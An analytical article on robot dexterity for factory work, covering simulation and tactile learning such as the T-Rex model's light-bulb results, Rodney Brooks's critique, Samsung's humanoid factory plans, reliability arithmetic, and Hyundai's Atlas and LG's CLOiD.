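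Contact is also difficult to simulate. A simulator calculates movement in small time steps, and when a metal part hits the edge of a hole, the force can rise from zero to its peak within one step. Many simulators handle this by letting the objects overlap slightly and then pushing them apart, which gives only an approximate force. Screwing a bulb into a socket is harder to simulate than a single collision because the two threads touch at several points and slide at the same time.

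Friction can cause errors even if the geometry is perfect. Suppose a simulated robot learns to press with 5 N because the simulated glass, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, requires only 4.4 N. If the real coefficient is 0.4, the robot needs about 5.6 N, so its fingers slip at 5 N.

A common remedy is to vary the friction from one attempt to the next. If it ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, a robot that can't feel slipping has to press with at least 7.4 N every time. That force is harmless to a sturdy bulb but could damage a delicate part. With touch sensors, the robot can learn to adjust its grip, but then the simulator has to reproduce the sensors too, including how their soft skin stretches and bends.

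Researchers increasingly combine simulation with real data. NVIDIA describes three such projects from the 2025 Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL). NeRD adds a learned model of movement to the simulator, and engineers can correct that model with measurements from a real robot. Dexplore uses recordings of human movement as a guide that the simulated robot can depart from. VT-Refine uses vision and touch to train robots for precise two-handed assembly, starting with real data, moving to simulation, and then returning to the real robot. Any of these would fit the brief description of Samsung's training, but no report identifies the company's method.

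### T-Rex and the light bulb

The most relevant published test of the bulb task is in *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The Korea Daily attributes T-Rex to Nvidia and Panasonic, but much of the team is at the University of California, Berkeley. The newspaper also reports that T-Rex appeared at CoRL, whose 2026 meeting was in November.

The team used a two-armed robot with its wheels, torso and head held still. Each hand has 22 degrees of freedom and a touch sensor in every fingertip, so the hardware is fairly close to what press reports describe for Samsung's HR. The sensors measure force and twisting in all directions and map how the fingertip's surface deforms. The robot also has one camera on its head and one on each wrist.

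Training had three stages:

1. The model learned general hand movements from 22,889 hours of video that people had recorded from their own point of view.
2. It then learned from 100 hours of teleoperated robot data with touch signals. Operators performed 22 basic movements, such as pressing and sliding, on about 200 household objects.
3. For each test task, it received about 100 further demonstrations.

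Cameras and touch sensors work at different speeds in T-Rex. The model plans 16 small movements at a time. It is trained on demonstrated movements *A* mixed with random noise ε as x = (1 − t)A + tε, and learns to predict the difference ε − A. To make a plan, it starts from pure noise at t = 1 and removes a little in each of ten steps. The first six steps, down to t = 0.4, use the camera images and a written instruction, and the last four use touch.

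The robot can therefore correct a plan by repeating only the last four steps with fresh touch data, without processing the images again. It does this four times per plan. At 30 movements a second, the rate at which the team recorded its data, it would make a correction about every 0.13 seconds.

Niu and colleagues tested the robot on 12 tasks, with 16 trials each and objects in varying positions. T-Rex scored 65% on average, compared with 35% for the best of six other systems. It did best at turning a page (96%) and worst at the light bulb (35%). It scored 47% at opening a padlock with a key, the task most like inserting a factory part.

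The robot received credit for finishing part of a task, so these scores are not the percentage of attempts it completed. In the bulb task, it earned 40% of the points for picking up the bulb, passing it to the other hand and holding the socket steady. Aligning the bulb and engaging the threads was worth another 40%, and the last 20% required the lamp to light. An average of 35% is less than a robot would get for completing the first set of steps every time and never threading a bulb. It amounts to 5.6 points out of 16, so at most five of the 16 bulbs can have lit up, and possibly none did.

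Niu and colleagues analyse a failed attempt at the bulb task in which the robot's right hand knocked the bulb against the base instead of inserting it, so the robot never began turning it. They attribute this to poor visual alignment and to moving too fast. In the padlock task, the key slipped out of the robot's fingers.

The team also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table shows percentage scores for the bulb, the padlock and the average across six tasks, including these two.

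| Version of T-Rex | Bulb | Padlock | Six-task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 35 | 47 | 65 |
| No touch signals | 20 | 23 | 42 |
| No 100-hour robot training stage | 20 | 22 | 45 |
| No human video | 9 | 10 | 34 |
| Neither human video nor the 100-hour stage | 5 | 6 | 18 |

With only 16 trials per task, the difference between 35% and 20% for the bulb could be partly luck. But removing touch lowered the score on all six tasks, so luck is unlikely to explain the overall result.

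T-Rex provides a rough standard for judging the CES demonstration. If a robot lights the bulb in five of 16 attempts, its chance of three successes in a row is about 3%. Three unaided successes in a row by Samsung's robot would be impressive if someone moved the lamp between attempts. If the lamp stays bolted to the table, engineers can programme its position in advance and remove most of the alignment problem that made T-Rex fail. Samsung can also work on this one task for months, whereas T-Rex had about 100 demonstrations of it.

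Samsung could build on the same data. Humanoid Guide's *NVIDIA and Berkeley open source T-Rex tactile robot model* reports that the public release in August included about 50 hours of recordings with touch data, half the amount in the paper.

### From household objects to assembly

The nearest comparison for sorting is *DexMove* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It combined the two methods Samsung reportedly uses, generating wrist and finger movements in simulation and recording touch from people wearing sensors on their hands. The robot moved objects around a table without grasping them, for example by pushing, and succeeded 77.8% of the time with six objects of different shapes and materials. It could also sort objects and tidy a desk on instruction.

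Pushing an object across a table allows much larger errors than assembly does. An error of one centimetre still leaves a box roughly in the right place, but it keeps a plug out of its socket. If a robot fails at pushing more than a fifth of the time, sorting a few objects at a trade fair is weak evidence that it could assemble a phone.

The padlock task comes closer, since a key has to enter a narrow slot and then turn. T-Rex's 47% again includes partial credit, 30% of which was available for picking up the key and the lock, so the robot opened at most seven locks in 16 attempts. Niu and colleagues suggest adding reinforcement learning for long tasks with tight tolerances, because these are hard to demonstrate by teleoperation. This is a good argument for Samsung's reported combination of methods, since the robot could learn the general movement by imitation and then the last few millimetres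 through practice.

Researchers are also still working out which touch signals matter. A fingertip sensor with a camera inside records the appearance of the contact, its shape and depth, and the sideways stretching of the skin in a single image. Le Fil Robotique's *Quels indices tactiles physiques comptent pour l'apprentissage par imitation riche en contacts* (2026) describes a real-robot experiment that separates these signals and tests how much each contributes to imitation learning. In T-Rex, the average on the six tasks was 59% with force alone, 54% with deformation alone, and 65% with both.

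### Brooks's case against learning from video

In September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the most popular way of training humanoids would fail. Brooks built humanoids at MIT from 1992 and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

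Brooks and the humanoid companies agree that a general-purpose humanoid makes economic sense only if it can use its hands about as well as a person. Figure and Tesla planned to teach this skill with videos of people at work, but Brooks objects that such videos leave out force and touch. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who lists further weaknesses of learning from demonstrations, including poor control of individual fingers. Holson guesses that the resulting robots are precise to about 1–3 cm, which is good enough for folding towels but is 100 to 300 times the error allowed for the steel pin.

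Learning from huge amounts of data has worked for speech, images and text, but Brooks argues that engineers in those fields first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for instance, commonly cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separate the frequencies, using methods that telephone engineers developed by finding out what a listener needs to hear. In Fortune's (2025) summary of his view, there is no comparable tradition for touch data, although the human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone.

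T-Rex supports the claim that video is not enough. Without touch signals, its average score on the six tasks fell from 65% to 42%. EgoScale, the strongest competing system, also trained on large amounts of human video and received the same demonstrations of each task, but it had no touch signals and scored 18% on the light bulb task.

Yet the same experiments show that video is very useful, because removing the human video lowered T-Rex's performance more than removing touch did. The robot recordings with touch lasted only 100 hours, less than half a per cent of the length of the video, but raised the average from 45% to 65%. If this holds for other robots, companies will need far less touch data than video. Brooks's objection would then apply to training on video alone, and much less to using video as a first stage.

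The results also give some support to Brooks's point about preparing the data. When the team fed raw force readings into another model, π0.5, its average across the 12 tasks fell from 17% to 6%. T-Rex instead compresses the recent forces on each finger into one of 64 typical patterns, a little like the frames used for speech. Without this step, it scored seven points lower on the six tasks. But the patterns were learned from data, whereas Brooks emphasizes processing that engineers design by hand around human physiology, so robots may be able to use touch without decades of such work.

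The bulb result fits his argument less well, because the failure that Niu and colleagues describe began with poor visual alignment, before the robot could make much use of touch. Better fingertip sensors might help it recover from hitting the base, but better vision and slower movements could prevent the collision.

Tactile sensors remain a weakness. *Scalable Tactile Sensing for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a workshop programme from the major robotics conference IROS, states that robotic touch "still lags far behind human capability" in resolution, coverage, speed and robustness. Niu and colleagues also report distorted signals, calibration drift and a lack of sensing in the palm.

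Samsung doesn't have to meet Brooks's full standard, however. He is judging robots meant to do any manual job, and one of Holson's tests is to hang up a shirt with a sleeve inside out. A factory robot can be useful if it performs only a few operations on known parts, though it has to do them far more reliably. HR reportedly has touch sensors, so it could avoid the weakness Brooks identifies. It is unclear whether Samsung's training data include touch, since "imitating human movements" could mean copying from video alone.

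Brooks also objects to the hand itself, which better training data would not fix. He writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong, robust and durable enough for real industrial use, which is why two-jaw grippers still dominate.

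## The tasks Samsung wants done in its own factories

Samsung can test whether jointed fingers withstand industrial work in its own plants, where it makes phones, televisions, appliances and chips. It plans to use robots there before selling them to anyone else.

### Samsung's own statements

Roh announced at CES in January 2026 that Samsung would deploy robots in its factories first and then in homes. Samsung would use the experience from its own plants to expand into other markets, according to New Kerala's *Samsung to Deploy Robots in Factories First, Then Homes, Says CEO* (2026). Roh also mentioned a test programme for robots on production lines, according to 황 and 박's *이재용, 취임 4주년 로봇 현장으로…휴머노이드 시연 참관* (2026). Samsung would put the robots to work once they reached "a certain level", a phrase that does not specify the required success rate.

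The plan of 1 March covers much more than robots. Samsung wants AI in every stage of production by 2030, from the arrival of materials to the shipment of finished goods. Software agents will look after quality, production and logistics, and engineers will try out changes in a *digital twin*, a simulation that mirrors a real factory. The announcement lists four kinds of robot:

- Operating robots run production lines and manage facilities.
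- Logistics robots handle and transport materials.
- Assembly robots carry out precision manufacturing.
- Environmental safety robots monitor places that people can't reach easily or safely.

Samsung described the first three together as "humanoid and task-specialized robotics" and didn't say which would have a human shape. Only the assembly robots clearly need precise manipulation, and even they could be arms bolted to a bench. The announcement doesn't name any specific operation, such as plugging in a cable.

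The chip division has its own plans. In March Yongho Song, who heads its AI centre, presented a future chip factory in which humanoids inspect the equipment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids... "Robots Inspect Equipment" [GTC 2026]*. The presentation used a digital twin of Samsung's first Pyeongtaek plant. In November ETNews's *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (2026) reported, citing industry sources, that the division had formed a robotics team for the jobs in its highly automated plants that still have to be done by hand. Roh runs a different division, so the new team doesn't mean that HR is going into chip plants.

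Roh's division, which makes phones, televisions and appliances, has a financial reason to hurry. 황 and 박 report that it lost 800 billion won in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung as a whole made an operating profit of 89.5 trillion won. They attribute the loss to costs such as rising component prices, which robots can't do much about, but robots could save on labour, defects and downtime.

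### Tasks from the press and from Samsung SDS

Press reports name more specific tasks. In October 황 and 박 reported, as hearsay, that Samsung was concentrating on lifting heavy objects, assembling parts precisely and inserting wires. Heavy lifting doesn't fit well with HR's reported payload of 5 kg. The Korea Daily describes phone production as picking up microscopic components, orienting them and placing them in tight spaces. It cites no source, so this seems to be the newspaper's own inference about what the hand is for.

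The best first-hand evidence comes from Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company, which presented tests of other companies' robots at an event in California at the end of August. SDS had chosen the jobs for these tests with Samsung affiliates. Walden Robotics, a company founded by former Toyota researchers, tried a general-purpose robot on handling parts and replacing consumables at Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which makes electronic components, and SEMES, which makes chip equipment. SDS also tested AI for skilled hand movements, supplied by a start-up identified only as "Company G", for high-precision work such as that at Samsung Display.

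SDS concluded that robots could feasibly do these jobs, and it plans further tests on site. However, it published no success rates or cycle times, and it has an interest in a good result because it had invested in Walden in June. The tests also show that the Samsung group is not relying on HR alone.

### Gumi and the 2027 trials

In July Roh announced an investment by Samsung SDS in Gumi, the southeastern city where Samsung has its smartphone plants. Samsung and Samsung SDS plan to build a mass-production system for humanoids and an AI data centre there, according to Newsis's *로봇에 모이는 삼성의 기술력…휴머노이드 사업화 속도* (2026). A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne also attributes the plan for a humanoid production line to Samsung.

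Gumi will also have a *data factory*, a site that collects recordings for training robots. 황 and 박 write that it will supply data from real workplaces. Such a site could quickly collect more data than university researchers have. Twenty operators each recording six usable hours a day would produce 120 hours, more than all the teleoperated robot data used for T-Rex. The recordings would be most useful if the operators used the same hand and touch sensors as the finished robot, so a late change to the hand could make some of them obsolete.

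Samsung's hiring suggests that it is also trying to reduce the amount of data it needs. Shin (2026) reports in *SamsungElectronics Expands Its U.S. Humanoid Robot Hub* that the company's American research arm was looking for someone to lead a new "Data Efficiency" organisation.

Accounts differ on how far work at Gumi has progressed. Kim writes that Samsung has been establishing the data factory and a pilot manufacturing line, while 황 and 박 describe the data factory and production base as plans. Headlines about "Samsung's robot factory" also easily blur the difference between a pilot line that makes robots and a phone line that uses them.

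The robots' first workplace trials should come in 2027. 이 reports in Newsway that Samsung will run proofs of concept, limited trials before any decision to deploy, at manufacturing and logistics sites in Roh's division. Newspim's *삼성, 갤럭시 제조 기술로 로봇 양산 도전…내년 자체 공장서 실증* (2026) also reports that trials are expected in Samsung's own plants that year. The trials are reportedly planned for the second half of the year and the pilot production line for the end of it. Samsung has not confirmed these dates.

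This leaves little time before 2030. Robert Playter of Boston Dynamics, the robot maker owned by Hyundai, said in January that customers typically need two to three years to adjust their operations to robots, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026*. If the trials go well, two to three years from the end of 2027 would take Samsung to the end of 2029 or 2030. Samsung could move faster because it is its own customer, but it has dozens of plants to convert. In March, Gizmochina (2026) described the plan as a roadmap rather than a finished product, and the factory plan is still a roadmap despite the prototype.

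### How a phone comes together

Phone production begins with the circuit board, and people do very little of this work. A machine spreads solder paste on the bare board through a stencil. Placement machines then pick up components with small suction nozzles, check their position with a camera and set them down on the paste. An oven melts the solder, and more cameras look for faults.

This is why The Korea Daily's description is misleading. Picking up, orienting and placing microscopic components is what standard automation does best. Some components are less than half a millimetre long, and a fast machine can place 30,000 of them in an hour. A robot hand that placed one every three seconds would place 1,200 an hour. The machines can work so fast because the job is predictable. Suppliers deliver the components on reels of tape, facing the same way, and the nozzle comes straight down on a flat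 board.

Final assembly is less predictable. The board, battery, cameras, speakers and screen must all fit into a crowded frame. Machines commonly apply glue, press parts together, drive screws that are easy to reach and run electrical tests. People do more of the work with parts that bend, stick or block the view of where they attach, though the split between the two varies by plant.

Flexible cables are the clearest example. These thin, flat circuits connect the screen, buttons and cameras to the main board. A machine holding one end of a rigid part can calculate where the other end is, but a cable's shape depends on how it came out of its tray and what it has brushed against since. Holding the cable further from the plug makes the plug's position even harder to predict. If the free length doubles, the same small sideways force moves the end about eight times as far, because the bending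 of a thin strip grows with the cube of its length. A worker therefore pinches the cable near the plug and guides the rest with another finger.

The worker then lines up the connector and presses until it clicks. A half-inserted connector is worse than an obviously loose one, because it may pass the electrical test and then come loose when the customer is using the device.

A machine can easily drive screws that are all alike and have clear space above them. But phones often use screws of several lengths, and a long screw in a shallow hole can damage the parts underneath. Sometimes a cable lies across the hole, so one hand has to hold it aside while the other drives the screw.

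Protective films are surprisingly troublesome to remove. A worker lifts a corner with a fingernail or tweezers and peels the film back without touching the lens or adhesive below. Static may then make the film stick to the worker's finger. A robot with soft fingertips grips well but has no hard edge for lifting the corner, and it also has to get rid of the film afterwards.

Inspection is partly automatic. Cameras measure gaps and find missing parts quickly, but a scratch may be visible only from one angle, and dust can look like a scratch. If 100 of every 10,000 phones have a scratch, a camera system that finds 95 of them and wrongly rejects 2% of the good phones will reject 293 phones. About two-thirds of these (198) are good, so someone has to pick up the rejected phones and look again.

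The pattern extends beyond phone manufacturing. PwC Korea's *Physical AI가 공장을 움직인다* (2026) argues that automation has taken over repetitive factory work, but people still do the checking, judging and adjusting. It adds that factories increasingly make many products in small batches, which gives workers more to adjust.

Engineers can automate most of these operations with a special-purpose machine if the volume is high enough. The table compares typical solutions with what a robot hand would have to do.

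| Operation | Purpose-built solution | Work for a robot hand |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible cable | A gripper shaped for that cable, and a fixture that holds the phone | Pinch the cable near the plug and guide the rest |
| Connector | A camera-guided arm with a force sensor | Align the plug by sight and touch, and stop at the click |
| Awkward screw | A second gripper that moves the cable, and a feeder for each screw length | Hold the cable aside and use a hand tool |
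| Protective film | A strip of sticky tape that pulls the film away | Lift one corner, peel the film and drop it |
| Second inspection | More cameras, with lights at several angles | Pick up the phone and tilt it under a lamp |

### Does the job need a humanoid?

The case for a humanoid depends on three premises: electronics products change often, retooling fixed machines is expensive, and a robot with hands can use the stations people use now.

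The first is clearly true of phones. Samsung replaces its main models every year, and moving one cable can make a gripper useless. But the cost per phone of new tooling depends on how many phones a station makes before the next change. Suppose the tooling costs $60,000 and the station handles one phone every 30 seconds for 20 hours a day, or 2,400 phones. Over 300 days, the tooling adds about 8 cents to the cost of each phone. If the station makes only 50,000 phones of that model, it adds $1.20. These illustrative figures suggest that frequent changes favour flexible robots mainly on small production runs. Special machines are easiest to justify for Samsung's best-selling phones, which would also give HR the most work.

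The second premise has good support. Fortune (2025) reports that changing what industrial robots do is difficult and expensive, so people are often the better choice for manufacturers that need flexibility. Much of that expense is for programming, though, and new software can reduce it for ordinary arms as well. Sanctuary AI, a Canadian company that used to concentrate on humanoids, has moved into AI for industrial robots. It reports a success rate above 99.5% for plugging in wires at a car-parts supplier, with a cycle time of 2.54 seconds. In The Robot Report, the company describes its approach as "hardware-agnostic", meaning the software isn't tied to one type of robot.

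A humanoid can keep the same fingers, but engineers still have to train it on the new cable and show that it handles the cable reliably. If this takes several weeks for every station, the robot loses much of its advantage over a new gripper.

The third premise is the strongest argument for hands. Factory stations are full of trays, clips, scanners and screwdrivers designed for human fingers. If a robot can use them, the company doesn't have to rebuild the station, and a worker can take over when the robot breaks down. But none of this requires legs, because a bench-mounted arm could carry the same hand. Kim Ui-gyeom's ILDA hand, for example, fits existing robot arms.

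Legs can make precise work harder. If a standing robot sways by 0.1 degrees, a hand one metre above the floor moves by about 1.7 mm, 17 times the error allowed for the steel pin. Pushing also disturbs the robot's balance. A horizontal push of 30 N at the same height shifts the centre of pressure under a 75 kg robot's feet by about 4 cm (30 × 1 / (75 × 9.8)). The controller can compensate for both effects, but an arm bolted to a bench hardly has these problems.

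A fixed arm also gets its power from the mains. The Korea Daily reports that Samsung's humanoid has two battery packs, which it can swap by itself to run around the clock. If this works, the robot could cover a 20-hour day, but the swaps take time and are another task it must do reliably.

Supporters of humanoids can reply that a robot could steady itself by bracing its forearm against the bench, as a watchmaker does, and use cameras to measure the distance between the plug and socket directly. Their better argument is that a humanoid can move between jobs. One robot could fetch a tray, load a machine, clear a jam and then cover for a missing worker at another station, while a fixed arm would stand idle if there was no work at its station.

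Wheels provide most of that mobility on a flat factory floor. Gizmochina considers Rainbow's wheeled RB-Y1 a likely candidate for Samsung's production lines. It doesn't tip over as easily as a standing humanoid or fall when the power fails. Legs are more useful where there are steps, or where an aisle is too narrow for a stable wheeled base.

Samsung may want its robot to have legs mainly for use in homes, which have stairs and clutter, rather than for assembling phones. Hauser told Reuters in September that the company's longer-term ambitions include household robots and help for older people. If so, Samsung would be using its factories to develop a general robot as well as to assemble electronics. That is a sensible business strategy, but it doesn't justify the cost of legs for work done at a bench.

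Robots would save Samsung less money in Vietnam and India, where it makes most of its phones, because wages there are much lower than in Korea. Covering a station for 20 hours a day takes two and a half workers on eight-hour shifts. A robot as fast as a person could therefore save $125,000 a year if each worker costs $50,000 a year, but only $20,000 if each costs $8,000. If the robot costs $100,000 to buy and $20,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in about a year in the first case and never in the second. These are round figures, but they make Gumi, in Korea, a more promising place to start than Samsung's largest phone plants for a robot of any shape.

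### Why 99% is too low

A robot that can do all these tasks still has to meet Hauser's standard of 99.99% reliability. At one operation every 30 seconds for 20 hours a day, it would fail about once every four days, compared with 24 times a day at 99%.

Failures add up over a phone's operations, as they did over the four steps with the steel pin. If each of ten operations succeeds 99% of the time, only 90.4% of phones get through without help, so about 230 of the day's 2,400 would need attention. If ten robots do the ten operations on one line and every failure stops it, the line stops 240 times a day, or once every five minutes. At 99.99% per operation, it stops two or three times a day.

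Yet other companies advertise much lower success rates. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) quotes the robotics company Generalist as calling its new model's success rates "production-level". Even Sanctuary AI's 99.5% would allow up to 142 failures in 20 hours at its very short cycle time. According to Christa's *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*, Xiaomi puts its humanoid at 98% on one station in its car factory, one percentage point below the human level. If people succeed 99% of the time there, it seems odd to demand 99.99% from a robot.

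The answer depends on the consequences of a failure. If a worker can fix each one in two minutes, the 24 daily failures at a 99% success rate take up 48 minutes, or 4% of the labour the robot has replaced. A factory owner could accept that, especially if one worker looks after several robots.

If each failure tears a cable and ruins parts worth $200, a robot with a 99% success rate destroys $4,800 worth of parts a day. If workers cost $50,000 a year, the robot saves about $340 a day in wages, so it would need a success rate of about 99.93% to save more than it destroys. If workers cost $8,000 a year, the savings fall to $55 a day and the required rate rises to 99.99%. That happens to match Hauser's figure, but a different price for the parts would give a different result. These estimates also exclude the cost of the robot and the damage that human workers do.

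Undetected failures are more dangerous than either kind, because a half-seated connector can leave the factory. A 99% success rate would be much less worrying if the robot could detect its own failures. If it detects 99% of them, has damaged nothing, and succeeds on 99% of its second attempts, its overall success rate is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 99.98%. Allowing a third attempt after a second detected failure raises that to about 99.99%. Touch sensors could therefore help as much by detecting bad insertions as by preventing them.

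This calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. But a robot that fails because a cable is bent the wrong way may fail again for the same reason. It would need to try a different movement the second time, and sometimes it should put the phone aside and call a person.

### How long a proper test takes

Showing a 99.99% success rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 consecutive successes. At 30 seconds per operation, that would take 250 hours, or 12.5 days at 20 hours a day. If the robot fails once, the total rises to about 47,400 trials and nearly 400 hours.

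A robot with a true success rate of exactly 99.99% will probably fail this test, because its chance of 30,000 successes in a row is only about 5% (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰). To have a 90% chance of passing, a robot has to fail no more than about once in 285,000 operations on average.

Samsung can shorten the test by running ten identical robots for 25 hours each, but this would miss faults that appear only after days of use, such as a stretching cable or a worn fingertip. It might also miss a bad batch of connectors, because factory failures tend to come in clusters. A convincing trial has to include several batches of parts, changes of shift and enough time for the hand to wear. The 250 hours are a minimum for one operation on one phone model, and a new model could require a new trial.

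Epoch AI, a research institute that reviewed what robots can do in 2026, uses a wider set of criteria: success rates, types of failure, speed compared with a person, cost, and whether a skill carries over to new objects and places. The last matters most for a humanoid, because a robot that has to learn every station from scratch loses its main advantage over a fixed machine.

Logistics would be an easier start for the 2027 trials. In a trial at Siemens, a humanoid called HMND 01 Alpha moved containers for human workers. Siemens reports 60 container moves an hour, more than eight hours of uptime and a success rate above 90%, and says the robot met all its targets. At 90%, 48 of the 480 moves in eight hours would fail. That would be unacceptable on a phone production line, but a container the robot fails to pick up is usually undamaged, and a worker can move it by hand.

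HR could carry small trays while Samsung trains its hand on cables and connectors away from the line. Loading parts into machines would be a reasonable next step, because the robot could use its fingers without risking a nearly finished phone. A successful trial would be useful to Samsung, but a much simpler gripper could do most of the same work.

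## Hyundai's Atlas and LG's CLOiD

Two of Samsung's Korean rivals are also starting with logistics. Hyundai Motor Group is training a humanoid called Atlas to supply parts to car assembly lines, and LG Electronics is testing one called CLOiD at a washing machine plant in Tennessee. Much more is on record about these robots than about HR because both companies have shown them in public and described them in official documents.

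### A robot built for lifting

Atlas is made by Boston Dynamics, an American company known for videos of acrobatic robots. Hyundai owns 88% of the company, according to The Decoder. Boston Dynamics (2026) unveiled the product version of Atlas at CES in January and said that production would begin immediately.

Boston Dynamics' *atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists Atlas at 1.9 metres tall and 90 kg. The robot can lift 50 kg briefly, 30 kg in sustained work and 20 kg with one hand. The sustained figure is six times HR's reported payload of 5 kg. The sheet also lists a reach of 2.3 metres without defining "reach", which IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026) takes to mean arm span.

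Atlas runs for four hours on a battery, or two with heavy lifting. It then walks to a charging station and changes its own battery in three minutes. With heavy lifting, the changes would take about half an hour of a 20-hour day. A battery recharges in an hour and a half, so a fresh one is ready before the robot drains the other.

Hyundai Motor Group describes Atlas's hands as "human-scale hands with tactile sensing", and the spec sheet places the sensors in the fingers and palm. Sensors in the palm are useful for handling large parts, which rest against it. Neither source gives the number of fingers, their force or the smallest pressure the sensors can detect.

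Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom. According to the robot catalogue Humanoid.Guide, this includes the hands, but the exact split is unpublished. If Atlas has six joints in each leg and seven in each arm, as many humanoids do, these account for 26. That leaves 30 for the hands, torso and neck, so each hand can have at most 15. HR reportedly has 20 motors per hand, which suggests its hands are more complex, unless Samsung uses two motors for some joints.

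The lifting figures show that the hand must be strong. A 20 kg part weighs 196 newtons (N). If the hand squeezes it from two sides and the friction coefficient is 0.5, each side has to press with 196 N. Kim Ui-gyeom's ILDA hand, by comparison, can press with 34 N at a fingertip. Atlas can press with much less force if it hooks its fingers under the part, as people do when they carry heavy things.

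### Putting car parts in order

Atlas's first regular job will be *parts sequencing*, which means arranging parts in the order the assembly line will need them. A car plant builds different versions of a car on the same line, so the next four cars might need black, silver, black and silver roof rails. The rails arrive in bulk, with one colour in each container. A worker reads the build order, takes the rails from the right containers and puts them in numbered slots on a rack. The rack goes to the assembly line, where another worker can take each part without searching for it.

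The main difficulty is choosing the right part. If the robot skips a part and fills its slot with the next one, every later car supplied from that rack gets the part meant for the car behind it. Software can prevent most of these errors by checking labels, and Atlas works with barcode scanners and radio tags.

The hand has an easier task. If a slot is 2 cm wider than the part, the part can be up to 1 cm off-centre and still go in, which is 100 times the error allowed for the steel pin. The robot can also keep the same grip from container to rack, so it needs little or no in-hand manipulation.

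Car parts are often bulky, and they may lie at the bottom of a deep container or on a high shelf. Holding 20 kg at the end of a 70 cm arm takes about 137 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder, compared with 34 for 5 kg, not counting the torque needed to support the arm itself. If a 90 kg robot holds 30 kg half a metre in front of it, their combined centre of mass moves forward by 12.5 cm (30 × 50 / 120), so the robot has to lean back to keep its balance. The shift is only about 3 cm for a 75 kg robot holding 5 kg at the same distance.

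Strength can be a disadvantage in fine work, because strong arms tend to be heavy. When a moving hand hits something, the energy of its motion goes into compressing the surfaces. For a moving mass *m*, a speed *v* and a contact stiffness *k*, this gives a peak force of

F = v × √(m × k)

At a hand speed of 5 cm per second and a stiffness of 20,000 N per metre, a moving mass of 4 kg hits with a force of about 14 N, and one of 16 kg with about 28 N. Halving the heavier arm's speed would reduce its force to about 14 N but lengthen the cycle time. Soft or yielding fingers also help, since they separate the part from most of the arm's mass. Atlas could therefore still learn delicate work, but the features that suit it to sequencing don't make that easier.

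### Hyundai's dates and the training centre

Hyundai's January plan was to introduce Atlas in 2028 for jobs with proven safety and quality benefits, such as parts sequencing, and to extend its use to component assembly by 2030. The first site would be Metaplant America, Hyundai's car plant in Georgia. According to IT之家, Hyundai confirmed both dates in July. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) also gave 2030 as the goal for assembly, so the schedule had not changed by late September.

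In October 2025 an earlier version of the robot, a research model 1.75 metres tall, tried the job by sorting roof racks for the assembly line in Georgia without human control, according to The Decoder, which cites CBS News' *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*. Neither company has published how many racks it sorted, how long each took or how many it got wrong.

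In 2026 Atlas moved into a training centre on the Metaplant site. The centre began pilot operations in June and opened fully on 22 September. Lee reports that the robots practise preparing materials and sorting parts into assembly order in a copy of a production area. Trainers teach them by teleoperation. Hyundai plans to put up a building about ten times as large in 2027.

The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes a film of this training, in which Atlas grips a car's wheel and tyre with both arms and lifts them. The film also shows two robots working in the same area, with researchers standing beside them. Boston Dynamics made the film with Hyundai and Bloomberg's media studio, so it is promotional. It is good evidence of the kind of work Atlas is practising, but not of how reliably Atlas does it.

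Hyundai says most tasks "can be taught in under a day", which is hard to reconcile with the gap of at least 18 months between the first training in Georgia and the first deployment. A day may be enough to produce a first working version, while proving that version reliable may take weeks. Hyundai must also show that the robot can work safely around people and handle new parts. The claim may also be optimistic, as no independent test supports it.

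The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reports that Atlas will begin its first tests outside the car industry in early 2027, at the chip maker GlobalFoundries. The tests are partly meant to find out which jobs a humanoid could do in a chip plant, so they are at an earlier stage than the work in Georgia.

The 99% success rate in the same article is for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged inspection robot, not Atlas. Two Spots in Singapore have made more than 90,000 inspections since April. Spot mostly has to walk up to a machine and record its condition, and it can come back later if a reading fails, so its success rate is very weak evidence that Atlas can pick up a part.

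Hyundai intends to use about 25,000 Atlas robots in Hyundai and Kia plants over the next few years. In October The Korea Daily reported that the group had built an American factory able to make 30,000 robots a year. This seems to be a mistake, because an official had told Lee nine days earlier that the factory was still being planned. Labour relations could also affect how quickly the robots are introduced. IT之家 reports that Kia's union has demanded a dedicated body to protect workers' rights as AI spreads.

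None of this shows how well Atlas would do at small-part assembly. "Component assembly" in a car plant could mean bolting on a heavy bracket or plugging in a wiring connector, and Hyundai hasn't said which it means. Only the connector work would compete directly with what press reports describe for Samsung's robot.

### CLOiD leaves the kitchen

LG presented CLOiD at CES 2026 as a household robot. In demonstrations, it took milk from a refrigerator, put a croissant in an oven, started the laundry and folded the dried clothes. These tasks involve light objects and allow fairly large errors, although cloth is hard to handle because it changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

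CLOiD has a head, a torso and two arms on a wheeled base. LG states that the torso tilts to change the robot's height, so it can pick things up from knee level and above. Each arm has seven degrees of freedom, and each hand has five independently driven fingers.

LG describes CLOiD's five fingers as independently driven, but that could mean only one motor per finger. Each finger could then curl without the others, but it might not be able to swing sideways or bend one joint while keeping another straight, as a person does when rolling a screw between thumb and forefinger. LG's description doesn't give the number of motors in the hand, which would settle the question.

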